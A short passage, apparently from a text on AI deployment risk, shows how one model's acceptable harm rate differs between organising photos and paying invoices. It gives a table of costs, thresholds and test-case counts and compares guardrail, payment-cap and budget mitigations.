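Suppose a company uses the same model for two jobs, organising customers' photos and paying suppliers' invoices. In each job, the model takes a million actions a year and the company accepts $100,000 in expected harm. The highest acceptable harm rate is

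r ÷ (number of actions × average cost of a harmful action).

| | Organising photos | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a harmful action | $10 | $10,000 |
| Highest acceptable harm rate | 1% | 0.001% |
| Harmless test cases needed for 95% confidence | 299 | About 300,000 |

If the model's true harm rate is 0.1%, it is allowed to organise photos but not to pay invoices. A threshold based only on the model's capabilities would be the same for both jobs.

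The company could add a guardrail that stops 99% of harmful payments, which would cut the rate to 0.001%. It could also limit each payment so that a harmful one costs at most $100, which would raise the acceptable rate to 0.1%. Even increasing the budget to $1 million would raise the acceptable rate for invoices to only 0.01%, a tenth of the model's actual rate.
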